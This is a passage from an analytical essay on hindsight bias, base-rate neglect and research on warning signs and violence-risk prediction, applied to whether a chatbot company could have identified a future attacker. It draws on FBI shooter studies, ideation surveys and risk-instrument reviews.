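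The evidence on judges is mixed. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges a case and told each group a different outcome of the appeal. The judges tended to pick the outcome they had heard as the one that had been most likely. In later experiments by the same researchers, judges deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for a search ruled much the same way whether or not the search had found anything. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) described the earlier evidence on judges as sparse and inconsistent. They found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence, according to *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Palo Alto University's summary of their article.

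### Outcome bias

In the drawbridge experiment, the jurors may have blamed the city because they thought the flood had been likely. Outcome bias can occur without that belief, as Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 by telling students the probability. In one of their cases, a physician recommended heart surgery with an 8% risk of death. Students judged the decision more favourably when they read that the patient had lived than when they read that he had died, although the stated risk was the same. The students who were asked about it said that the outcome should not count.

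This bias can also make an intervention look bad. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment in which students and adults on jury duty judged a lawsuit over an illegal police search. Participants sympathized more with the plaintiff when the search had found nothing than when it had found incriminating evidence, although the legality of a search does not depend on what it finds. Similarly, if a company refers two users to the police over similar threats, officers may find a rifle and a list of names in one home and a frightened teenager in the other. The first referral will look wise and the second heavy-handed, even though the company knew the same things about both users when it decided.

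### How large the effect is

Psychologists often express such effects as a difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. With an effect of that size, a person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

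*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, called the effect small. It reported a correlation of 0.17, which converts to about 0.35 on the other analysis's scale, so the two roughly agree. It also estimated how many people would decide differently because of the bias. The estimates ranged from 0% to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on the circumstances. The upper figures applied to unfamiliar tasks, and judging a stranger's chats for signs of murder is unfamiliar to almost everyone.

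Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the one in which students had to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60, larger than the average in either meta-analysis. Seda and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one more failure, from 2024. That study, like the Brazilian one, looked at depressive symptoms, so the two may not be independent.

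These failures are a reason to distrust any exact figure for the bias. They concern neutral passages with no one to blame, so they do not test how people judge a therapist or a city after someone has been harmed. Most experiments on that question point in the same direction, but they are fewer and mostly smaller. It seems reasonable to expect that knowing the outcome moderately increases blame, but this research does not justify assuming that hindsight causes every harsh verdict.

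### When the outcome is real evidence

A serious objection to all this is that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones do, so an outcome should be some evidence of the decision's quality. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, notes that judges often have to decide whether to treat an outcome as such evidence, and criticises courts for doing this unsystematically.

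Fischhoff accepted part of the objection. He imagined a judge who had seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the judge then learned that the Gurkhas had won a fifth, the judge could properly raise the probability of a Gurkha victory from 50% to, on a simple count, three in five.

An attack can likewise teach a company something about a class of users, but usually less than it seems to. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for writing about shootings. It thinks that either one in 10,000 of the owners will attack someone or one in 100 will, and it considers both equally likely. If staff picked one account at random in advance and its owner then carried out an attack, the company should become 99% sure of the higher figure, because that outcome is 100 times more likely at the higher rate.

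After a real attack, however, people look at the account because its owner attacked, so they have learned only that at least one of the 10,000 did. That is practically certain under the higher risk and has a 63% chance under the lower one. The probability that the higher figure is right should therefore rise only from 50% to 61%. Counting the attackers would be far more informative, since the company should expect about 100 under the higher risk and one under the lower.

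An outcome can also be evidence about what the decision-maker saw. If a patient dies after an examination that left no records, it is rational to suspect that the doctor missed a visible symptom. Some of the harshness in the experiments may come from similar reasoning, since people who read a summary of a therapy case could suspect that the real therapist saw signs that the summary left out. This inference is weaker with a chatbot because the conversation still exists. Once investigators have the full text, they can't learn anything more about what was said from the fact that an attack followed, though the attack may still give them a reason to check how much of the text the reviewers read.

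Roese and Vohs argue that knowing an outcome is useful for deciding what to do next but causes error when assessing somebody who could not have known it. Their example is a tumour that is unmistakable on a second X-ray. The second image should guide the patient's treatment, but it does not show that the first doctor should have seen the tumour on an earlier image that looks normal. Similarly, a company can be right to loosen its referral criteria after an attack without having been wrong to apply the old ones before it.

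An outcome does not change which probability was reasonable beforehand. If the evidence in June supported a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack, an attack in February does not prove that estimate wrong, because one in 1,000 such users will attack. The attack could prompt a search for evidence that the estimate was careless, such as earlier cases that nobody followed up, but that evidence would have counted against the company before the attack too.

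### Which remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias, the simplest remedy, has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review by Fischhoff. Kamin and Rachlinski list other remedies that failed in earlier studies: asking people to try harder, making the task more personally relevant, and paying them for unbiased answers.

Considering how things might have turned out differently works better, but only if people do it. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, clinicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Some first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

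Kamin and Rachlinski tested a courtroom version on a third group, the remaining 25 of their 76 students. The judge in the recording reminded these jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine the flood had never happened. Fourteen of them (56.0%) found the city liable, compared with 57.7% without the instructions. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the successful studies had made participants state their reasons, whereas these jurors only had to imagine alternatives and may not have done so.

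Roese and Vohs report experiments in which people had to explain how a different outcome could have come about. Producing two explanations reduced hindsight bias, but producing ten increased it. People found the tenth explanation hard to think of and took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who were familiar with a task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

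Withholding the outcome is the only method that could remove the bias completely. Legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors judge a defendant's conduct before they learn what it led to. Kamin and Rachlinski see enormous practical difficulties, since jurors will guess from the fact that there is a trial that something went wrong. It is easier to hide the ending of a chat log, at least from readers who have not already learned the outcome from the news.

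### Neglecting the base rate

Even a reader who doesn't know the outcome can badly misjudge warning signs by ignoring how rare attacks are. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this kind of mistake in 1973. They gave people short descriptions of men drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. The answers were almost the same whether the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers or the reverse, because people mostly judged how well the description fitted an engineer.

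People neglect base rates less when they see counts instead of percentages. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites this finding alongside Kahneman and Tversky's. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot users, people would read that the system flags 8 of the 10 future attackers and 99 of the 990 other users, rather than 80% and 10%. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that changing to counts like these raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%.

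Base-rate neglect probably explains more of the feeling that an attack was obvious than hindsight does. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an ending roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. If a flagged user really had a one-in-1,100 chance of attacking, doubling the odds would make it about one in 550, which is still far from obvious. But a reader who ignores the base rate might put the chance at 30% from the tone of the conversation alone, and doubling those odds makes it 46%. The calculation is only illustrative, because Fischhoff found that less likely endings gained more, and the least likely one he tested had a probability of about 6%, far above that of a planned attack.

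## Case studies of attackers and surveys of everyone else

A warning sign is informative only if future attackers show it more often than other people do. The police investigate attackers thoroughly afterwards, but nobody investigates the people who say and do similar things and never hurt anyone, so criminologists know a good deal about the first group and much less about the second.

### What the FBI found in 63 shooters' files

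*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 of the 160 shootings that the FBI had counted in American public places between 2000 and 2013. It left out attacks that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, and attacks for which the police files held too little about the shooter's life. The 63 attacks killed more people on average than the 97 excluded ones and happened more often in schools and places of worship, so the results describe planned, deadly and well-documented attacks better than they describe shootings in general.

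Two researchers read each file and separately coded 104 variables on subjects such as money troubles, gun purchases and grievances. A third person also read the file, and the three settled their differences. They counted a behaviour as "concerning" only if the file showed that somebody had noticed it and felt more than slightly uneasy. The shooters averaged 4.7 such behaviours, and every shooter had worried at least one person.

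| Sign | Share of the 63 shooters |
|---|---|
| Had a target whom others could have identified beforehand | 64% |
| Worrying behaviour related to mental health | 62% |
| Leakage | 56% |
| Bought a gun legally for the attack | 40% |
| Threatened or confronted a target | 35% |
| Suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the year before | 33% |
| Studied earlier attacks | 21% |
| Approached or watched the target | 14% |
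| Researched the site | 10% |

Some of these figures are probably too low, because the coders answered yes only when they had evidence. In 46% of cases they could not tell whether the shooter had studied earlier attacks.

Leakage means telling someone else, directly or indirectly, about an intent to attack. Silver and colleagues counted hints, boasts and fantasies as leakage, whether in conversation, school assignments or online posts. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 and 28 of the 55 adults had leaked. Bystanders reported some kind of concerning behaviour to the police in 41% of cases, but the files contained no example of anyone reporting leakage.

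The US Secret Service and the Department of Education had earlier found a similar pattern in schools. Bryan Vossekuil, Robert Fein and colleagues (2004) examined 37 attacks between 1974 and 2000 by current or recent students who had deliberately chosen to attack at their school. In about four out of five attacks, someone else knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning something. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly.

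Threats and leakage are therefore quite different warning signs. A person planning an attack has good reason not to warn the victims, and Silver and colleagues cite several studies in which direct threats did not correlate with later attacks. Of the 22 shooters in their sample who threatened or confronted a target, 21 did so in person and only three in writing or electronically. A system that searches text for threats addressed to a victim would have found little in these cases.

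### A sample with no harmless people in it

Each percentage in the table is an estimate of a sign's sensitivity. A system that recognised every case of leakage but no other sign would have caught 56% of these shooters. Somebody had usually noticed something, which contradicts the common belief that such people simply snap.

Even as estimates of sensitivity, the figures could be too high or too low. Much of the evidence came from relatives and acquaintances whom the police interviewed after the attack, and people who know the outcome tend to misremember their earlier suspicions, which would make the figures too high. But the sample contains only attacks that went ahead. If leakage gets some plotters caught, those who reach their target will be the ones who talked less, and 56% will understate how often people with serious plans talk about them. Silver and colleagues suggest comparing completed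 attacks with plots that the police stopped.

The study cannot provide a false-positive rate because it includes no one who showed the signs and stayed harmless. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and warn readers not to use the findings as a checklist. One of their two comparisons with the general public shows why the warning matters. The FBI could confirm that 25% of the shooters had been diagnosed with a mental illness. Silver and colleagues cite an estimate that 46% of American adults would qualify for a diagnosis during their lives. The two figures measure slightly different things, since many people who would qualify never see a doctor. Leaving out the shooters whose history was unknown raises their share only to 40%. On these numbers, a diagnosis does not help distinguish shooters from other adults.

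The coders also knew what every person in their files had gone on to do. One shooter had expressed interest in becoming a sniper like a character in *The Turner Diaries*, a white-supremacist novel. The coders counted this as leakage, probably rightly, but the same remark from someone who never shot anyone might have been dismissed as an ugly comment about a book. Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fitted the outcome they knew, and there is no reason to think people who read police files are immune. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that some facts look more important in retrospect. To measure the effect, researchers could mix in the histories of people who never attacked anyone, remove the outcomes from all the files and ask the coders to mark the signs again.

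### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's online trail

The effect is easier to see in one person's history. *The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'* (Herberhold, 2026) reconstructs the Tumbler Ridge attacker's online life from archived posts, court documents and news reports. Herberhold, a social worker who treats young people at risk of violence, has spent more than three years observing the True Crime Community, an online fandom centred on mass killers. She concludes that the attacker was probably a member.

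Her model sorts members into three types. "Romanticizers" have crushes on killers and often state in their profiles that they do not condone the violence. "Idolizers" admire killers and imitate their clothes and writing, but cannot carry out an attack even if they want to. "Identifiers" feel inspired by an attack and believe they could commit one. She classes the Tumbler Ridge attacker as an Identifier, citing these signs:

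- a YouTube channel about hunting and guns, and a photograph with a gun on Reddit
- the violent ChatGPT conversations that led to the ban
- a Reddit post about the fire she started at home
- posts about loneliness and wanting friends, along with family instability and dropping out of school
- a game on the platform Roblox in which she played a shooter in a shopping mall

The fire and the ban would have worried a careful reader even before the attack. Other items look ominous mainly because of what came later. The attacker's mother had recommended the YouTube channel to her own friends on Facebook in 2021, and the photograph was taken on the way to a hunt. It is not unusual for a teenager in a remote British Columbia town to hunt or to feel lonely. Herberhold herself says that playing the Roblox game does not indicate danger on its own.

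She also warns that belonging to the community does not mean someone will become violent, and that many members are more likely to harm themselves. She advises assessors to look for a cluster of behaviours that suggests planning. This advice is sensible, but one case cannot show how well it works. Identifiers are defined partly by their belief that they are capable of an attack, and it is easy to attribute that belief to someone who has just committed one. A proper test would have assessors sort many members' profiles without knowing what those members went on to do, and then count how many of the supposed Identifiers attacked anyone.

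### How many people imagine killing someone

Most people have probably fantasized about killing someone at some point. Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets surveyed American undergraduates in 1993, and 68% recalled at least one such fantasy, according to *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a later paper on measuring violent thoughts. *The Criminology of Homicidal Ideation* (DeLisi, Tahja and colleagues, 2016) gives the results by sex as 73% to 79% of men and 58% to 66% of women. Most of the fantasies arose from ordinary conflicts, such as humiliations, lovers' quarrels and disputes over money or traffic.

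The psychologist David Buss later ran a survey of 5,000 people, 375 of whom were murderers. He found that 91% of men and 84% of women had imagined committing murder, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005). Such fantasies are so common that an investigator learns almost nothing from discovering that a killer once had one.

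Recent violent thoughts are less common than lifetime ones, but still far too common to identify attackers. In *The association of polyvictimization with violent ideations in late adolescence*, Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues (2021) followed young people who had started school in Zurich in 2004. At 17, 60% reported thinking at least once in the past month about killing, hurting or humiliating someone. According to the University of Cambridge, where Eisner works, 25% of boys and 13% of girls had imagined killing a person they knew, and by the age of 20 these figures had fallen to 14% and 5.5%.

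Violent thoughts were much more common among people who had been mistreated. Eisner and colleagues asked about 23 kinds of mistreatment, such as taunts, beatings and sexual coercion by a partner. Their model predicts that 56% of 17-year-old boys with none of these experiences in the past year will have a violent thought in a given month, compared with 97% of boys with ten. A chatbot that flagged violent fantasies would therefore flag many bullied teenagers. Some of them may need help, but that is a different reason to notice them than the risk that they will attack someone.

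These surveys do not show that violent thoughts are irrelevant. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* that convicted murderers and school shooters often have a persistent preoccupation with grievance and killing, and that a widely used tool for assessing violence risk includes an item on violent thoughts. Persistence may matter more than having the thought at all. Most surveys count anyone who had the thought even once, so they do not measure how many harmless people have a similarly persistent preoccupation.

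The share of people answering yes also falls quickly as the questions move from thought to action. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, questioned 5,726 pupils aged 12 to 18 in the Chinese province of Anhui about the previous six months. Of these pupils, 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% plans, 1.3% preparations and 0.6% attempts.

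The last of these figures is hard to take literally. It amounts to 600 in every 100,000 pupils, about 50 times the annual homicide rate that Su and colleagues quote for Americans aged 15 to 24. Perhaps some pupils were joking, or counted a fight in which they had wanted to do serious harm. A school that received such an answer could not assume that the pupil was a would-be killer.

How researchers collect the information matters at least as much as whom they study. DeLisi and colleagues searched the records of 863 American offenders on supervised release and found evidence of homicidal thoughts in only 12%, far below the share among Kenrick and Sheets's students. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report, gives a figure of 0.25% for a national sample of American emergency departments. Offenders and hospital patients are unlikely to have fewer such thoughts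 than students do. Records include only the thoughts that people told someone who wrote them down, while anonymous questionnaires also pick up thoughts that people keep to themselves. Conversations with a chatbot probably reveal more of these thoughts than records do, but fewer than anonymous questionnaires.

### Extremists' warning signs in the general public

In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) asked ordinary people about a list of signs that researchers had used to study terrorists. Their data on terrorists came from an existing set of 125 people who had planned or carried out an ideological attack alone in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. For the public, they recruited 2,108 adults aged 18 to 50 through a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked 706 of them the most sensitive questions directly.

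Of those 706 people:

- 19.6% had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda
- 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others
- 10.9% had interacted with extremists online
- 7.1% had searched online for extremist material
- 3.3% had access to a stockpile of weapons
- 0.1% had tried to recruit others to form an extremist group

People may hide such things even in an anonymous survey, so Clemmow and colleagues tried an indirect method with the other participants. One group saw lists of harmless statements and reported only how many were true of them. Another group saw the same lists with one sensitive statement added to each. The difference between the groups' averages should equal the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applied. The method failed badly, and one estimate was that minus 40% of people had interacted with extremists online. The researchers therefore relied on the direct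 answers, which are probably too low if they are wrong.

The terrorists were more likely than the public to have criminal convictions, a history of substance abuse, a diagnosed mental disorder and a recent job loss, and to have expressed a desire to hurt others. But the public reported a larger number of ordinary troubles, such as money problems, broken promises and being ignored by someone important to them. On average, the public reported 5.3 of the less sensitive events and circumstances in this category, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists.

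Clemmow and colleagues point out that members of the public described their own lives, whereas the information about terrorists came mostly from news reports and court papers. A journalist is unlikely to mention that a terrorist's friend once broke a promise. The results are therefore not good evidence that money problems protect people from terrorism, and the same weakness affects every comparison between the two groups.

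Of the 2,108 people surveyed, 22.6% knew of someone with an extremist ideology and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. After an attack, it often emerges that a friend or classmate had heard something alarming. If about one person in 13 has witnessed a threat of extremist violence, many others have heard something similar from someone who never acted on it.

### Comparing the same sign in both groups

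A likelihood ratio is easiest to calculate for suicidal behaviour, because Silver and colleagues give its frequency in both groups. Of the 63 shooters, 21 (33%) showed signs of it in the year before the attack. A national survey found that 4% of American adults had seriously thought about suicide within a year. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8.

This difference is real, but the sign is still almost useless for identifying shooters. The FBI counted 30 active shootings in the United States in 2017, a record at the time. The country had about 250 million adults. If a third of the shooters were suicidal, that would be 10 people, compared with 10 million suicidal adults if the rate was 4%. About one suicidal adult in a million would therefore have become an active shooter that year.

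The ratio of 8 may be too low. Silver and colleagues had too little evidence to judge 28 of the shooters, and if those 28 resembled the rest, the share would be 60% and the likelihood ratio 15. The survey also counted people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, while investigators could count a shooter's only if they left a trace. However, the ratio is probably lower among the flagged users a chatbot company's reviewer would see than among adults in general, because many harmless users who write about violence are also in distress.

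The closest comparison for leakage among the public is the 12.8% of participants in the survey by Clemmow and colleagues who had expressed a desire to hurt others. Dividing the shooters' 56% by 12.8% gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. This is rough, because the shooters were American and 94% male, while most of the survey's participants were women and about half lived in Britain. Wanting to hurt someone is also less specific than intending to attack them, so real leakage should distinguish the groups better than this ratio suggests.

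The two signs might work better together. Homicidal and suicidal thoughts were almost uncorrelated among the 863 offenders DeLisi and colleagues studied. If the same were true of the public, few harmless people would show both signs. If the signs were also unrelated among shooters, the two likelihood ratios could be multiplied to give a combined ratio of about 36. But offenders on supervised release are an unusual group, and teenagers who tell a chatbot that they want to die may well also tell it that they hate everyone at school.

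### Do rarer signs work better?

At most 100% of attackers can show a sign, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 100% divided by the share of the public who show it. This makes it possible to rule out some signs without any data on attackers.

| Sign | Group surveyed | Share who report it | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever imagined killing someone | American students | 68% | 1.5 |
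| Imagined killing someone they know, past month | 17-year-olds in Zurich | about 19% | 5 |
| Expressed a desire to hurt others | Adults in Britain, the US and western Europe | 12.8% | 8 |
| Searched for extremist material | The same adults | 7.1% | 14 |
| Access to a stockpile of weapons | The same adults | 3.3% | 30 |
| Planned a murder, past six months | Chinese pupils | 2.8% | 36 |
| Prepared for a murder, past six months | Chinese pupils | 1.3% | 77 |

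The upper limit on the likelihood ratio is much higher for rarer and more specific signs. But if one person in a million will attack, even a likelihood ratio of 77 raises the chance that someone with the sign will attack to only about one in 13,000. Real ratios will also be lower than these limits, because no sign appears in every attacker.

Many people, including OpenAI until it revised its criteria, have treated a specific victim as a sign of seriousness. Silver and colleagues found that 40 of the 63 shooters had a target, but only 16 had leaked an intent to harm that target. A company that waited for users to name a victim could therefore miss three quarters of such attackers, unless attackers confide more in a chatbot than these shooters did in other people. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a target. Harmless people also name their victims. The Zurich teenagers had imagined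 killing someone they knew, and people who fantasise about murder typically think of a partner, a rival or a boss. A name may help protect the person named, but on this evidence it is unlikely to distinguish attackers from other people very well.

*Getting a weapon.* Of the shooters, 40% bought a gun legally for the attack, but investigators learned the purpose of the purchase from what followed. A shop assistant, or a chatbot answering a question about rifles, has evidence only that somebody is buying a gun, and Americans buy more than ten million a year. If one adult in 20 buys a gun in a given year, the likelihood ratio for buying one is about 8. Another 35% of the shooters already had a gun and did not appear to have bought it for the attack, so a system that checked only for new purchases would miss them.

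*Scouting and research.* Few harmless people are likely to watch a building to plan an attack, so this sign could have a very high likelihood ratio, but its sensitivity is low. Only 14% of the shooters had approached or watched their target, and 10% had researched the site. Silver and colleagues suspect that most had no need to, since 73% had a known connection to the place they attacked.

Such signs also tend to come late. More than half of the shooters whose preparation time was known spent a week or less getting weapons and equipment. Planning usually began earlier. Of the shooters whose planning time was known, 77% planned for at least a week. Someone who reviews a user's account eight months before an attack, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2025, may find fantasies and grievances but would not usually find preparations.

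Few studies have tested any of this with a proper comparison group. Clemmow and colleagues cite a review of research on the causes of terrorism that found only six. Their own results suggest that signs closer to an attack better distinguish terrorists from the public. The terrorists averaged 1.6 of the sensitive signs from the period before the attack, against 0.1 for the public, a sixteenfold difference. For sensitive signs from a person's background, such as convictions, the averages were 1.35 and 0.41. A ratio of averages is not a likelihood ratio, and the terrorists' figures come from sources that focus on this kind of detail. Even so, the gap is probably too wide for reporting habits to explain entirely.

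A chatbot company would learn most from comparing attackers with people who hold similar views or have similar fantasies but never act. In one such study, described by Clemmow and colleagues, Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller compared terrorists with non-violent radicals. The terrorists were less educated and less likely to have a job, but the groups did not differ in alienation, experiences of discrimination or religiosity, three explanations people commonly offer after an attack.

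DeLisi and colleagues also had a comparison group, since 88% of their offenders had no recorded homicidal thoughts. The other 12% had more arrests for murder, attempted murder, kidnapping, armed robbery and aggravated assault. But the evidence of homicidal thoughts included statements that offenders made while committing a crime, such as threatening to kill someone during an assault, so some of it came from the same violence the researchers were trying to relate it to.

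### What people tell chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI released figures for some kinds of alarming conversation in a post announcing changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. These are the only measurements in this section from a chatbot's actual traffic.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that OpenAI found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of its weekly users. That is about 1.2 million of its more than 800 million weekly users. Another 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

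The weekly figure is hard to convert into a yearly one. If different people made up the 0.15% every week, 7.8% of users would show these signs over a year, about seven times the 1.1% of American adults who make serious suicide plans in a year. Probably many of the same people show these signs week after week, or OpenAI's measure also picks up talk that falls short of a plan. ChatGPT's users may also be more troubled than the average adult.

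Whatever the explanation, suicidal talk could not be used to identify people who would attack others. Even if 1,000 of those 1.2 million people were future attackers, more than 99.9% would not be.

The release has no comparable figure for violence towards other people, which is the figure that matters most for judging the Tumbler Ridge decision. The changes covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

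As a rough guess from the surveys, the number of people who have told ChatGPT that they want to hurt others could be large. If 12.8% of its users have ever expressed such a desire, and one in 100 of those has expressed it to the chatbot, that would be about a million people. The one in 100 is an invented figure, which only OpenAI could replace with a real count. Separate counts for fantasies, named victims and questions about weapons would be more useful than a single total.

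Such counts would also help in judging combinations of messages that look harmless one at a time. Mother Jones describes the chat logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court and asked when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. A law student, someone avoiding crowds or a hunter might ask one of these questions. Probably very few users ask all of them, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the number.

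More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that largely keep OpenAI from looking at what they write. A threat assessor told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence at work. The people involved may have used private accounts, but if they used their employers' accounts, OpenAI's system probably could not have flagged them.

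## Follow-up studies: how well violence can be predicted

Studies of attackers start from an attack and look back. In a follow-up study, researchers first assess a group of people, wait months or years, and then record who became violent. The group includes people who did not become violent, so a single study can measure sensitivity, the false-positive rate and precision. Most of this research concerns prisoners and psychiatric patients, because courts and hospitals have to decide whom to release. In a smaller number of studies, researchers follow people who made threats, who have more in common with the users a chatbot company flags.

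### Formulas and structured judgement

Until the late 1980s, psychiatrists judged whether a patient was dangerous mostly from an interview and their own experience. Studies found little support for these judgments, and hospitals and courts moved to structured instruments, which come in two kinds.

An assessor using an actuarial instrument, such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), scores the person on fixed items like age and past offences and adds up the scores. A table then converts the total into a probability, based on the share of people with that total who became violent in an earlier study. In structured professional judgement, the assessor also goes through a fixed list but then decides personally whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The best-known example is the HCR-20, a 20-factor list often used in psychiatric hospitals.

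Neither formulas nor assessors clearly predict violence better. Fazel, Singh and colleagues found no difference in accuracy (*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, 2012), although some earlier reviews had favoured formulas. Singh, Fazel and colleagues later found that people rated high-risk by a formula had 25% lower odds of violence than people rated high-risk by an assessor (*Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, 2014). They attribute this to where they had set the cut-off for a high score, rather than to assessors being better at spotting violent people.

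### What studies in prisons and hospitals found

Fazel's review is the most useful starting point because it reports more than the area under the ROC curve. It combined 73 samples from 13 countries, covering 24,847 people and nine widely used instruments. The reviewers left out the studies used to develop the instruments, which tend to overstate their accuracy, and studies in which people scored old files while knowing the outcome. Over an average of about four years, 24% of the people committed an offence of some kind.

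Four of the instruments are meant to predict violence. In the typical sample for these four, 32% of people became violent. The table applies the review's pooled results to 1,000 such people.

| Rating | Became violent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk | 294 | 435 | 729 |
| Low risk | 26 | 245 | 271 |

The instruments flagged 92% of the people who became violent and 64% of those who did not. Precision in the table is 40%, close to the median of 41% that Fazel and colleagues report across the samples.

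They also give the number needed to detain, which is how many people judged to be at risk an institution would have to hold to prevent one of them from becoming violent. It equals one divided by the precision, and the median was two. The base rate in these samples was high enough that an institution detaining people at random would need to hold only about three. The likelihood ratio of a moderate or high rating is only 1.4, because almost three quarters of people received that rating.

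A 2001 review put the number needed to detain at six. Fazel and colleagues contrast this with their own result and say violence was about as common in both reviews, with a median base rate of 26% in the older one. But at that rate, the number needed to detain would be below four even if people were detained at random, so the figure of six must assume that violence is much rarer.

The instruments' low ratings were more reliable. Only about 9% of people with a low rating became violent, although most people who did not become violent were not rated low. Fazel and colleagues concluded that courts and hospitals should not use these instruments as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

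Newer evidence is no more encouraging. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. The pooled area under the curve for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 across instruments. Only nine studies reported measures such as sensitivity and precision, with precision ranging from 30% to 74%. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of weak statistical analysis.

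People labeled "high risk" became violent at very different rates in different samples. Across Singh and colleagues' 57 samples, the median was 13% per year, but for one instrument, the HCR-20, the figure ranged from 5% to 100%. High-risk people were violent more often in places where violence was also more common among everyone else. An assessor who takes a probability from an instrument's manual without knowing the local base rate could therefore be badly wrong.

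### Will better data help?

Researchers designed the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study to avoid the flaws of earlier research. They followed 1,136 patients discharged from several American psychiatric hospitals and recorded 134 characteristics that might be related to violence. They learned about later violence from repeated interviews and other sources, whereas many studies rely on convictions alone. They then built a classification tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. When researchers tested the tree again in a study published in 2005, the area under the curve was 0.63 or 0.70, depending on how they defined violence.

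Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, doubts that predictions can get much more accurate. Accuracy rose only a little between 1970 and 2000, and he suspects that some of the rise came from better measurement of violence. He also suggests that violence may be partly a matter of chance for each individual, in which case no amount of information about a person would make prediction perfect. If the same patients lived through the same year again, different ones might become violent, because a quarrel happened or a friend stepped in.

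The more recent Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV) is a free online calculator with 16 items. Its developers used a far larger sample, the records of 58,771 patients with schizophrenia-type or bipolar disorders. *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness*, which introduced OxMIV, presents it mainly as a support for clinicians' decisions. In *Validation and recalibration of OxMIV in predicting violent behaviour*, researchers tested it on 637 Dutch patients, 9% of whom became violent within three years. The area under the curve was 0.67, and the tool underestimated individual patients' risks until the researchers adjusted it. OxMIV is simpler and cheaper than the older tools, but on these patients it was no more accurate than they were.

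### Moving a tool to a population where violence is rarer

A chatbot company cannot use the 41% from Fazel's review to estimate its own precision, because far fewer than 32% of its users will become violent. Buchanan shows how to convert such a figure. In one study, the VRAG had a sensitivity of 73% and a false-positive rate of 37%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. The table keeps the sensitivity and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the base rate. The last two rows use the invented base rates from the example of a billion chatbot users.

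| Population and outcome | Base rate | Precision | Number needed to detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample in Fazel's review, violence | 32% | 48% | 2 |
| American survey, any violence within a year | 17% | 29% | 3.5 |
| Patients in a trial of antipsychotic drugs, serious assault within six months | 3.6% | 7% | 15 |
| Chatbot users, serious assault within a year | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 500 |
| Chatbot users, planned lethal attack within a year | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | about 500,000 |

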